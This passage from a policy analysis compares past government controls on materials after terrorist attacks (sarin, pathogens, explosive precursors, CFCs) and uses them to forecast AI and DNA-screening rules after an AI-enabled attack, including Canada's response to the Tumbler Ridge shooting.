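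| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the bacterium that the rules didn't cover also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole increase for anthrax and Ebola. Dividing their increases by that bacterium's increase leaves a factor of 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

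Even those figures may be too high. Morse objects that the study did not consider the kind of research being done, and that animal experiments in high-security laboratories cost more. Morse helped design the original rules and has an interest in defending them, but the objection is a good one. The government greatly increased funding for this research after 2001, and some of the money probably went to work that was slower to produce papers.

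The research continued under the rules. The number of papers rose, new authors entered the field, and more institutions took part, although more authors also left. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4 per cent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens.

### Oslo, July 2011

On 22 July 2011, Anders Behring Breivik set off a fertiliser bomb in Oslo and then shot people at a youth camp on an island. He killed 77 people, eight of them with the bomb.

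Four days after the 2011 Norway attacks, the European Commission promised to speed up rules on chemicals that people can use to make explosives, according to RIA Novosti's *EU to speed up chemicals sales restrictions after Norway attacks* (2011). Norway is not in the EU, but the Commission already had a bill, which it had proposed in September 2010 following a 2007 action plan. In the European Parliament (2012), a supporter of the bill opened her speech by recalling the massacre.

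The EU adopted the regulation in January 2013, and it applied from September 2014, more than three years after the attack. It limited the general public's access to chemicals such as concentrated hydrogen peroxide. It partly replaced differing national laws that some member countries already had.

The regulation did not address the shooting, which killed most of Breivik's victims. Stopping only the bomb would have saved about a tenth of those who died. The regulation might not have stopped the bomb, because it was aimed at members of the public and Breivik had rented a farm, which gave him an ordinary reason to buy fertiliser.

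Attackers soon used home-made explosives again, in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016. The European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2017) summarises a Commission report that cites a finding by Europol, the EU police agency, that such explosives were still among terrorists' preferred weapons. This shows that determined groups could get around the regulation, though there might have been more bombings without it.

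The EU tightened its rules after the Paris and Brussels attacks, which prompted a review of the regulation that led to a new proposal in 2018 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2019). Parliament approved the replacement by 616 votes to 7 (Parltrack, *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*), and it has applied since February 2021. By then the EU had been working on the problem for more than 13 years. American officials started work on ammonium nitrate at about the same time as the EU and have not finished their first rule.

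### A control on materials that clearly worked

None of these laws has a measured effect on the number of attacks. The clearest success in controlling a material is the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which is unrelated to terrorism. An essay in the newsletter The Option Space uses the treaty to examine when a shocking event leads to an international agreement.

In 1974, two scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. Chemical companies successfully lobbied against regulation for a decade. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals themselves. Governments have since phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

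A UN agency had already done preparatory work for a treaty. The chemical company DuPont had opposed regulation, but came to support it because it had developed profitable alternatives to CFCs. The treaty included trade sanctions and a fund to help poorer countries comply.

Under the ozone treaty, governments wanted manufacturers to switch to other chemicals because the replacements did less damage to the ozone layer. When a bomb maker switches ingredients, however, the bomb may be just as deadly. The treaty is therefore good evidence that governments can control a widely used material, but poor evidence that doing so would stop people who are trying to cause harm.

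### What the cases have in common

| Event | What drew attention | Likely bottleneck | What governments controlled | Time until the control applied | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, March 1995 | Nerve agent on the subway | Unclear: chemicals, or the first police investigation | Sarin and similar chemicals | 46 days | None known |
| Oklahoma City, April 1995 | A destroyed federal building | Bulk purchase of fertiliser | Death-penalty appeals, but not fertiliser | No federal sales rule after 31 years | Nothing to measure |
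| Plague order, May 1995 | Plague by post | The supplier's check on its customer | Transfers of listed pathogens | 23 months | One confirmed loss in 3,412 later transfers |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Anthrax in the post, weeks after 11 September | Probably a trusted insider | Who may hold pathogens; insiders only after 2010 | 22 days for the first rules | No reported thefts in 2004–2010; costlier research |
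| Oslo, July 2011 | A bomb and a massacre | Guns for most deaths, fertiliser for the bomb | Public access to explosives precursors | About 3 years | None known; home-made bombs stayed common |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | A hole over Antarctica | Production of CFCs | CFCs and similar chemicals | 2 years to agree a treaty | 98% phased out |

Governments restricted a material after four of the five attacks and scares, and the public rarely encounters most of those restrictions. These cases therefore don't support a general rule that governments choose visible measures over controls on materials, as aviation security might suggest. There are four plausible reasons why Oklahoma City, the exception, turned out differently.

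Governments often adopted controls that were already drafted or that built on existing rules. The Japanese law implemented an existing treaty, the 2001 and 2002 pathogen laws built on the 1997 rule, and the EU's bill was ten months old when Breivik attacked. No draft was ready at the time of the plague order, but officials wrote one in time to attach it to a bill already under consideration. Nobody did the same for fertiliser. This pattern fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which a finished proposal has a large advantage. But a draft is not enough on its own, as the American fertiliser rule has been in draft since 2011.

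Controls on fertiliser affect many more ordinary users than controls on nerve agents or pathogens. Almost nobody has a peaceful use for sarin, and only a few hundred American laboratories hold listed pathogens. Farmers, mines and builders use ammonium nitrate or explosives made from it, and the American proposal would make every buyer register. The EU reduced this problem by mainly restricting sales to the general public and leaving professionals freer to buy. That made its rule easier to pass, but an attacker could get around it by posing as a farmer. Synthetic DNA is more like pathogens than fertiliser in this respect, because most people never buy it.

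Industry opposition can't fully explain weak American controls. Chemical companies did delay the ozone treaty for years, and fertiliser sellers had obvious reasons to dislike a registration scheme. But C&EN's *Congress Extends Security Program For Chemical Facilities* reported that a leading trade group applauded when Congress renewed the chemical plant programme in 2014, and companies told GAO in 2026 that they missed having the watchlist checks. The programme ended anyway, because it had an expiry date and a single senator was able to block its renewal.

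Clear evidence of the cause doesn't explain which of these attacks led to national laws, though The Option Space lists it among the conditions that help bring about international agreements. Congress acted within weeks of the anthrax letters, while nobody knew who had sent them, but didn't regulate fertiliser after the Oklahoma City bombing, even though everyone soon knew what the bomb was made of. Clear evidence seems to matter more for whether the control fits the attack. Officials wrote the first anthrax laws with outsiders in mind and turned to insiders only after the investigation pointed to one.

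A ready draft law and little burden on users best explain what governments controlled, but five attacks and scares are too few to separate four possible explanations. For example, sarin had both a draft law and almost no legitimate users, so we can't tell from the Tokyo attack which mattered more. Oklahoma City is the only exception, and almost anything unusual about it could be the reason.

The cases are also famous, partly because important laws followed them, so counting only such cases exaggerates how often governments restrict a material after an attack. The train bombings in Madrid and Mumbai, for instance, led mainly to more police and cameras. The Option Space has the same problem, because it chose its cases partly for how often people cite them in debates about AI.

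Lists like these also leave out controls that were in place before any attack. Germany passed no new biosecurity law in response to its 2001 anthrax hoaxes, but it had since 1900 required scientists working with dangerous pathogens to hold a state licence.

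## What states would probably regulate after an AI-enabled attack

AI played no part in any of those attacks. The closest example of a government responding to a killing that involved AI is Canada's reaction to the Tumbler Ridge shooting of 10 February 2026, in which one person killed eight others.

### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

Besides the shooter, Canadians could blame OpenAI, the police and the health system. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. The police had seized guns from the family home a couple of years before the attack and returned them after a successful court petition, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The health system had dealt with the shooter several times, after police took the shooter for psychiatric assessment.

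The returned guns may have had nothing to do with the deaths. Three days after the attack, police said they had never seized the main gun used at the school or the shotgun used at the home. But CP24's *FBI documents on Tumbler Ridge murders reveal gaps in Canadian gun control* (2026) describes chats in which the shooter allegedly planned to use an SKS semi-automatic rifle that police had confiscated and returned. As of October, police had not publicly identified the gun models the shooter used.

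Canada had no AI law to apply. Global News' *Minister 'disappointed' in OpenAI, but why is AI regulation taking years?* (2026) reports that an AI bill and an attempt to regulate online harms both died in Parliament before the 2025 election. Privacy law allowed OpenAI to warn the police but did not require it to. Two weeks after the shooting, ministers summoned the company to Ottawa, and the justice minister said the government would make changes if OpenAI did not make them quickly.

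Before Parliament acted, OpenAI told ministers that under its revised rules it would now refer the same account to the police, and it promised a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

By the end of April, the government sounded more cautious. Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, wanted to see OpenAI's internal rules before regulating and warned that "hard cases make bad laws". OpenAI's software had flagged the account, but people at the company had decided not to tell the police, so the culture minister, Marc Miller, called the failure "fundamentally a human error". The government had not yet decided whether its planned online-harms bill would cover chatbots.

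Six weeks later, the bill did cover chatbots. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* describes three duties specific to chatbot companies: reducing the risk that a chatbot produces harmful content, reducing the risk that it behaves harmfully, and having emergency measures for users in crisis. A new regulator could audit and penalise companies.

The bill's best-known provision bars children under 16 from having social media accounts. The ban would not have affected the shooter's use of ChatGPT, because it does not apply to chatbots and the shooter was at least 17 when OpenAI closed the account.

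The bill also leaves out the rule most closely related to what went wrong, a national threshold above which companies must report a threat. Companies would have to disclose their criteria for notifying the police, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026), but could still set those criteria themselves. British Columbia had asked for a national threshold, and Miller replied that OpenAI already had a reporting procedure and had applied it badly, according to Global News' *B.C. calls social media ban for kids 'promising'* (2026).

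Some objections to a reporting duty are reasonable. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) warned in March that companies could hardly detect dangerous users without analysing private conversations. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, adds that reporting every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police. The police also knew the shooter already, so a report from OpenAI might have led only to one more visit. It might instead have led them to search the house for guns, but the public evidence doesn't show which would have happened.

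Ten months after the shooting, Bill C-34 has not become law. It passed its second reading on 29 October, and the committee is likely to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass. Setting up the regulator would then take about 18 months (Global News, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*). If the bill became law in early 2027, the regulator would start work about two and a half years after the attack.

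The shooting is probably a better explanation for the bill's coverage of chatbots than for the bill itself, because online-harms legislation had been in preparation for years. There was also a second AI scandal that winter. In January, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make millions of sexualised images of women and children without their consent. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* cites both Grok and Tumbler Ridge.

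### Guns and psychiatric care

Canada did much less that was new on guns and mental health.

| Area | Under way before the shooting | New since the shooting | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Planned online-harms bill; earlier bills had died | OpenAI's new rules on telling the police; duties for chatbot companies in C-34; lawsuits | C-34 in committee |
| Firearms | Review of which guns to ban; rule on licences for people under protection orders | No major new law | Licence rule published; SKS still on sale |
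| Mental health | Planned review of British Columbia's Mental Health Act | $200 million for a new school and the health centre in Tumbler Ridge | Coroner's inquest still to come |

The licence rule is the only binding measure in the table, and the shooting did not cause it. The government opened a consultation on the rule a week before the attack, to complete a 2023 law, according to the Government of Canada's *Proposed Regulations Amending the Firearms Licences Regulations* (2026). The rule takes gun licences from people under protection orders, which courts often issue in cases of domestic violence. Rebel News, which is campaigning against the rule, reports the government's estimate in *New Liberal rule will take gun licences from 6,157 Canadians a year*. The rule would cost $210.6 million over ten years, and its benefits would match that cost if injuries and deaths fell by 0.4 per cent.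 The rule would probably not have stopped the Tumbler Ridge shooter, whose licence had apparently expired in 2024.

The government had announced its review of gun classifications in December 2025. By late October 2026, the review's advisory group had not met, according to Global News' *Group assisting long-planned review of firearms — including SKS — has yet to meet*. In British Columbia, the Representative for Children and Youth's *Putting Children and Youth at the Centre* already discussed a forthcoming review of the Mental Health Act in 2025. In July, the province announced 132 more beds for involuntary psychiatric care, but Fraser Health links them to the advice of a scientist the province appointed in 2024.

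Canada has usually responded to mass shootings with gun laws. After a gunman murdered 14 women in Montreal in 1989, Parliament tightened the rules on buying and storing guns and later created a national registry. In May 2020, weeks after a rampage in Nova Scotia, the government began a ban that now covers about 2,500 types of gun, according to Global News' *Mass shootings have prompted Canadian gun laws to change over the decades*. But after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the government's main new proposal was about social media and AI.

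One explanation is that AI drew attention away from guns. Another is that Canada had already banned so many guns that it had less left to do, and the SKS is hard to ban because many Indigenous hunters use it. Evidence about OpenAI's role also emerged sooner than evidence about the guns. The public learned what OpenAI had done within two weeks of the attack, but eight months later still did not know which guns the shooter had used. The Canadian Shooting Sports Association could therefore argue that nobody had shown that banning another gun would have prevented the murders. One case isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but the difference in evidence matters for biological attacks, where a chat log might also turn up long before anyone traces the material.

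Courts can also respond without a new law. The family of a wounded 12-year-old sued OpenAI in March, and British Columbia sued it in California in September. If such claims succeed, AI companies may report more users to the police to avoid paying damages, whatever Parliament decides.

### The Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombings

In the United States, two smaller attacks in 2025 led to no AI law. On 1 January, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The soldier died and seven other people had minor injuries. Police said the soldier had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the local sheriff said it was the first such case in the country that he knew of. Less than three weeks later, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI. The bombing had nothing to do with that decision and evidently did not make it harder.

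On 17 May, a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. Court papers released in June said he had used an AI chatbot to research explosives and that an acquaintance had supplied ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser used in the Oklahoma City bombing. Police arrested the acquaintance. The federal rule on ammonium nitrate sales remained stalled, and the government did not strengthen controls on AI models either.

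California passed an AI law that September, but it came from a dispute over a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. The two bombings suggest that a chatbot's involvement isn't enough to produce a law when few people are hurt. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed far more people, six of them children, and a company had noticed the danger and kept quiet. People might have been much less angry if the chatbot had merely answered questions.

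### AI laws and DNA rules already in place

Canada had almost no AI rules before Tumbler Ridge. The United States and the European Union now have several, so after an attack, either could strengthen an existing rule instead of writing a new one.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main requirements | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models, with extra duties for large companies | Publish safety plans; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
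| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Publish safety plans; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models offered in the EU | Assess and reduce large-scale risks; report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025 |
| White House accord | Companies that agreed to it | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary; signed September 2026 |
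| NSTM-6 | Federally funded buyers of synthetic DNA | Buy only from suppliers that screen | Applies in full from October 2027 |
| Bills in Congress | DNA suppliers | Screen orders and customers | Not passed |
| EU Biotech Act | Makers and sellers of synthetic DNA in the EU | Screen orders and customers | Adoption expected in 2027 |

AI companies already have legal duties regardless of who their customers are, while American DNA suppliers have none when they sell to private buyers. If legislators simply strengthen existing laws, they will find it easier to add a requirement to an AI law than to create a DNA screening law.

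American AI laws mostly require disclosure. Under SB 53, a developer must write, publish and follow its own safety plan, but no official has to approve a model before release. After an attack, legislators could require official approval, outside audits, or reports of dangerous users. Only some of these would raise *e*, the share of attackers who are denied help. An audit that finds weak safeguards doesn't raise *e* until the company fixes them.

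These laws would also affect which evidence officials receive first. SB 53 treats an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it would cover the hundreds of deaths in the unscreened-order case. After discovering its model's role in the deaths, the developer would have 15 days to notify California under SB 53 and 72 hours to notify New York under the RAISE Act. The DNA supplier would have no such duty, so officials could have a detailed account of the chatbot's role while detectives were still looking for the supplier.

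### Why AI rules might come first

One reason to expect AI rules first is that people could blame a well-known company, perhaps with evidence that its staff had seen a warning. Solomon said he summoned OpenAI because it had "failed, by their own admission". A DNA supplier that broke no law and never looked at the order would be harder to blame, because its staff would have seen no warning.

AI companies are also easier to reach than DNA suppliers, which are far more numerous and mostly outside the United States. A government can call in the heads of the few companies with the best closed models, as Canada did within two weeks, and get promises from them before it has any legislation.

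The third reason is that legislators have AI laws to amend, though this advantage is limited because Congress also has two screening bills ready. At the federal level, the accord is voluntary and NSTM-6 is an executive policy, so Congress would have to pass a new law to bind private companies in either field.

### Why they might not

AI is worth far more to most governments than fertiliser or pathogens were. Solomon said in 2025 that Canada would avoid "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", because the government wanted businesses to adopt AI quickly. A rule that made chatbots much less useful would annoy hundreds of millions of people, while few people had reason to oppose the pathogen rules.

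Industry lobbying has so far weakened AI laws more than it has prevented them. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm, then signed a milder law a year later. After an attack, companies would probably accept publishing and reporting requirements to avoid liability or limits on what they can build.

American companies could argue that a pause or a licensing system would let Chinese developers catch up, but that argument has little force against a duty to report dangerous users. If the attacker had used a Chinese model, rivalry with China would help regulation to pass. Several American states banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices within weeks after it became widely known in January 2025. Extending such a ban to the public would be an obvious response to an attack, but it couldn't remove copies of an open-weight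 model that people had already downloaded.

A government might also treat the attack as a matter for the police or the army. The United States invaded Afghanistan within a month of the attacks of 11 September 2001. If a foreign group carried out an AI-enabled attack, military action and sanctions could make up most of the response in the first months. If the attacker were a citizen acting alone, police would want more surveillance. Chatbot conversations would be an obvious place to look, and monitoring them would also be a kind of AI regulation.

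Most of these objections apply to expensive or drastic AI rules, such as a pause in development, and are much weaker against audits, incident reports and requirements to warn the police. A government under pressure could therefore adopt a modest AI rule at little economic cost, and probably would, though the rule might not reduce the risk.

### International routes

States would probably also look for an international response, because the model, the DNA supplier and the attacker could all be in different countries. They have three main routes, each suited to different controls.

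**The UN Security Council** can act quickly and bind every UN member. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September, it required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. In April 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The resolution also requires states to control "related materials", which include equipment and technology on international or national control lists.

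A similar resolution would suit DNA synthesis and chemical precursors. The Council could require every state to make its DNA suppliers screen orders, which would fit an approach that all members already accept. Enforcement would be the weak point, because Resolution 1540 has a committee that reviews states' reports but no inspectors. A state could pass a screening law and never test whether its suppliers comply. For AI, the Council could require states to punish people who use models to build weapons. It is unlikely to limit the models themselves, since the United States and China are home to the leading developers and can each veto a resolution.

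**Export-control groups** are suited to controlling equipment. The Australia Group could lower its threshold for DNA synthesizers to cover the machines that small laboratories buy, but China and Russia are not members. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate controls on arms and on technology with military uses. It works by consensus and Russia is a member, so Russia could block new controls. Its controls also exempt technology already in the public domain. Export controls could therefore help keep a closed model's weights from crossing a border, but could do little about a model that anyone can download.

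**Talks between the United States and China** could achieve the most on DNA screening, because so many suppliers are Chinese. Under the earlier assumptions, if China joined the United States and the EU in requiring screening, the share of persistent attackers stopped would more than double. If both governments agreed, each could check the other's compliance fairly easily by placing disguised test orders, as the MIT researchers did.

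An agreement on AI models would be harder to check, because each side would have to let the other examine some of its most valuable technology. In the best-known agreement so far, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 only that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. After an attack, an agreement on open-weight models would be more useful, and many of the best of these models are Chinese. The two governments could agree to test them for weapons risks before release. Neither would have to reveal how it trains its closed models, and each could check the other's compliance by testing the published models.

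International action on DNA therefore looks more practical than international action on AI, even though national governments may find AI rules easier to adopt. Action on DNA would still depend on relations between the United States and China at the time. If American officials blamed a Chinese model or a Chinese DNA supplier for the deaths, talks could become impossible when they would be most useful.

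### A forecast by type of attack

The table gives rough odds that the US government would adopt each kind of rule within two years of an AI-enabled attack that kills more than 50 people in the country. It counts only new federal rules that bind private companies or buyers. The percentages are judgements based on the earlier cases and on which proposals are ready, so each could easily be wrong by 20 points. The differences between rows are more reliable than the individual figures.

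| Attack and findings | New AI rule | New control on materials |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered virus; investigators find the chat log and the DNA supplier | 75% | 75% (screening) |
| Engineered virus; they find the chat log but not the supplier | 75% | 45% (screening) |
| Engineered virus; they find the supplier but never learn that AI was used | 30% | 75% (screening) |
| Nerve agent; they find the chat log | 65% | 40% (precursors) |
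| Bombing or shooting; they find the chat log | 50% | 25% (explosives or guns) |

The odds of a screening law depend mostly on whether investigators find the supplier, which would decide whether screening fared like cockpit doors or like secondary barriers. Even if they don't find the supplier, the odds are still 45 per cent, because the screening bills exist and governments restricted a material after four of the five earlier attacks and scares.

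In the third row, the public would see the attack as an ordinary biological one, so the 30 per cent is roughly the chance that Congress would pass a binding AI law within two years even without an attack.

A new control on chemicals is less likely because precursors have so many industrial users and Congress has already let its chemical plant programme lapse. The figure for bombings and shootings reflects two different precedents. The United States never regulated fertiliser sales after Oklahoma City. But after a gunman killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, it banned bump stocks, the devices that had let him fire faster. The Supreme Court overturned that ban in 2024.

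The chance of a new AI rule would also depend on the type of model the attackers used. If it was a closed model, the government could question its developer and demand changes within days. If they ran an open-weight model on their own computer, there might be no company that could cut off their access and perhaps no chat log on any server. Politicians might then try to restrict the release of open-weight models. Such a law would face much more opposition, including from universities and small companies, so a new AI rule would probably be 10 or 20 percentage points less likely than after an attack with a closed model.

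If investigators found that the attacker worked in a laboratory with permission to hold the pathogen, Congress might tighten the vetting of scientists, as officials eventually did after the anthrax letters. It could do so even if the scientist had used a chatbot every day, because neither AI nor DNA orders would be the obvious target for regulation.

The EU would probably speed up the Biotech Act, much as it sped up its rules on explosive precursors after the Oslo attack, and also tighten its guidance to AI developers. China already regulates public chatbots and has had a biosecurity law since 2021, so its ministries could order both developers and DNA suppliers to make changes without a long legislative debate. Canada would probably add to Bill C-34, which may be law by then, because it has no bill on DNA that is as far along.

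Companies would act first. Within days, AI developers would probably block more questions and report more users, and some DNA suppliers would start checking every customer. Executive orders could follow within weeks. A president could tighten NSTM-6 for federally funded buyers but would need Congress to bind everyone else, and legislation could take a year or more. In the meantime, investigators could help DNA screening most by tracing the supplier and announcing what they found, which would move the case from the second row of the table to the first.

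## Whether symbolic AI rules would crowd out effective controls

The forecast estimates the odds of each kind of rule separately, so it doesn't account for any effect an AI rule might have on the chance of a screening law. If passing an AI rule makes a screening law less likely, the country could end up less safe than if the AI rule hadn't passed.

An AI rule that makes a screening law less likely to pass does net harm if the lost screening would have prevented more attacks than the rule does. In the worked example, screening alone cuts successful attacks by 50 per cent. Suppose a screening law has a 75 per cent chance of passing, and the two controls work independently. An AI rule that cuts attacks by 20 per cent does net harm only if it lowers that chance by more than 31 percentage points. A nearly symbolic rule that cuts attacks by 2 per cent does net harm if it lowers the chance by about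 3 points. Crowding out is therefore a serious objection to symbolic AI rules but a fairly weak one to AI rules that work.

### How one rule could displace another

| Channel | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Legislative time | Legislators have room for only one bill about the attack, and the two measures can't share it |
| Agency money and staff | The same agency enforces both rules on a fixed budget |
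| Public satisfaction | People who have seen an AI law pass stop asking for anything else |
| Political support | Both laws need the same backers, who are less willing to help a second time |
| Rules that are hard to repeal | The AI rule keeps using up money or attention after officials know that it doesn't work |

There is little evidence that AI rules would crowd out other controls by using up legislative time, because Congress can pass different measures in one law. It put pathogen controls in the same 1996 act as limits on death-penalty appeals, and it required stronger cockpit doors in the same law that created federal airport screeners. A small bill can still run out of time if nobody attaches it to a larger one, and the two screening bills are about to. Mehta and Hopkins list congressional gridlock among the main obstacles to screening, but it has held up screening even though no federal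 AI law was competing with it.

Money is a more plausible channel in the United States, because NIST would do much of the work for both rules. It houses the federal centre that tests AI models, and under NSTM-6 it must also verify screening software and place disguised test orders, if it has the funds. If Congress gave NIST a large new duty to test AI models but no extra money, NIST could easily cut the test orders because few people would notice. Bueno de Mesquita's model, in which hidden spending falls as visible spending rises, predicts this. A letter from the Office of Representative Julia Brownley (2024) describes regular tests of this kind as critical for finding weaknesses in screening. But the cut is a prediction and has not been observed. Suppliers would also pay for most of the screening themselves, so a shortage of agency money is a greater threat to the quality of screening than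 to the passage of a screening law.

Screening could lose political support in two ways. Legislators who had fought AI companies over one law might not want another fight, although screening has few determined opponents. The greater danger is that screening becomes associated with one side of the AI debate. Its supporters currently include people who want much stricter AI rules and people who want hardly any, and some of them might drop it if a party leader presented it as part of a disputed AI package.

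Aviation provides the best evidence on rules that are hard to repeal. The American limit on liquids in carry-on bags has lasted 20 years, and it takes up passengers' time on every trip. A law that only makes AI companies publish safety plans would be much less of a burden, so it could be useless for decades without displacing many other controls. It could still affect the response to a later attack by giving legislators an obvious law to strengthen.

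### The carbon-tax experiments

Public satisfaction is the only channel that researchers have tested experimentally, and they tested it on climate policy and pensions rather than weapons. The economist Richard Thaler pointed out in 2017 that people who warned of this kind of crowding out cited no evidence for it. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein say this lack of evidence led them to run six experiments, which they published in 2019.

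Participants read about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a nudge, a mild measure that changes people's default choice without forbidding anything. Under this nudge, electricity companies would put households on a green energy plan unless they opted out. Participants then imagined they were policymakers. In the first three experiments, some could adopt the tax or nothing, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. The later experiments varied which policy participants had to decide on first.

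| Participants and set-up | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support when the nudge was available or came first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| 800 people online, tax described mildly | 72% | 63% |
| The same experiment, tax described as painful | 46% | 38% |
| 802 people online, green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| The same experiment, nudge about retirement savings | 44% | 44% |
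| 1,208 people online, half of them asked about energy | 61% | 43% |
| 641 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

People could support both the carbon tax and the nudge, but support for the tax usually fell when the nudge was also on offer. Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, but the pooled effect on support for the tax is about 0.3 standard deviations, which is modest but clearly not zero. The effect also appeared among policy graduates, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced public policy, so expertise didn't prevent it. The retirement nudge had no effect on support for the tax, which suggests that people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies, and that support fell only when they saw both as answers to the same problem.

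In the last experiment, the researchers tried to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70 per cent when participants decided on it first and 60 per cent when they decided on the nudge first. Support rose back to 72 per cent when the researchers explained that the nudge would do little to reduce total emissions, and to 73 per cent when they explained that revenue from the tax could reduce other taxes. Neither explanation noticeably reduced support for the nudge.

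DNA screening may be more like the nudge than the tax, and a strict AI rule more like the tax. The researchers think the tax lost support because it would have cost people money, while the nudge offered hope of solving the problem for free. DNA screening would cost most voters nothing, whereas a strict AI rule that made chatbots refuse more questions would bother far more people. The AI rule would undermine screening if it were the nudge and screening were the tax, but the experiments found no sign that a burdensome policy reduces support for a mild one. When participants decided on the tax first, the nudge was just as popular.

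The experiments don't show whether a symbolic AI rule would crowd out a more effective control, because ordinary users would barely notice the rule and both measures would be painless to voters. People could still feel that the government had dealt with the problem. The participants were also answering hypothetical questions about a slow problem, while voters after an attack would be frightened and might want every measure at once. A fall in support matters only if it changes what legislators do, and 55 per cent support is still a majority, unlike 43 per cent.

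The simplest precaution, which follows from the last experiment, is for a minister announcing an AI law to say plainly that the law does nothing about companies that sell DNA without checks. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) similarly recommends being accurate about how much small climate measures achieve and presenting them as steps towards a larger goal. Politicians have a reason to ignore this advice, since few want to launch a law by listing its gaps.

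### Do warnings about one danger distract from another?

The carbon-tax experiments measured support for policies, but people may also have a limited supply of concern, so that alarm about AI would leave less for unscreened DNA. Critics of AI companies have argued for years that talk of human extinction similarly distracts from harms such as bias and misinformation.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested that argument in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

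The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose slightly, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase could be due to chance.

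One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an online essay welcoming the study, accepts that people sometimes use one worry to dismiss another but argues that this is the exception.

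The two sets of experiments are compatible because people can stay just as worried about a problem while feeling less need for a second policy once they have a first. After an AI-enabled attack, news about the chatbot probably wouldn't make the public less afraid of synthetic DNA, but an AI law might make people less insistent on doing something about it. However, Hoes and Gilardi measured reactions to a few headlines, not to months of news dominated by one subject. Legislators and reporters also have limited time, so they may neglect one subject for another even if survey participants can worry about both.

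### How an AI order brought screening with it

The 2023 executive order on AI is the clearest case of an AI policy strengthening another control, DNA synthesis screening, instead of crowding it out. DNA companies had formed a consortium for voluntary screening in 2009, but progress was slow afterward. The order directed the government to reduce the misuse of synthetic DNA and RNA, and within six months the White House science office published a framework that tied federal research money to screening by DNA suppliers.

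The framework's later history shows the risk of that arrangement. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, and a new order on the safety of biological research reopened the framework that May. In June 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) complained in a letter to the science office that it was still unclear whether a new framework existed. NSTM-6 did not replace the old framework until November.

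Screening therefore survived the revocation of the order that had produced it, but its status was unsettled for nearly two years. It probably survived because people supported it for reasons other than AI. Mehta and Hopkins attribute its momentum to bipartisan concern about national security, support from industry and a series of biosecurity incidents. The revocation may not have caused most of the delay, since the order that reopened the framework was about biology.

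This history suggests that linking screening to AI can get it started quickly but is a poor way to keep it in place. After an attack, a president could again add screening to an AI order within weeks. Supporters would then need to put it in a separate law before the next change of government.

### The letter of June 2026

AI companies have also pushed for screening directly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed the open letter of June 2026. Two think tanks organised it: the Foundation for American Innovation, which leans conservative, and IFP, whose analysis of the DNA supply chain is also among the main arguments for screening. The DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed too, according to *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

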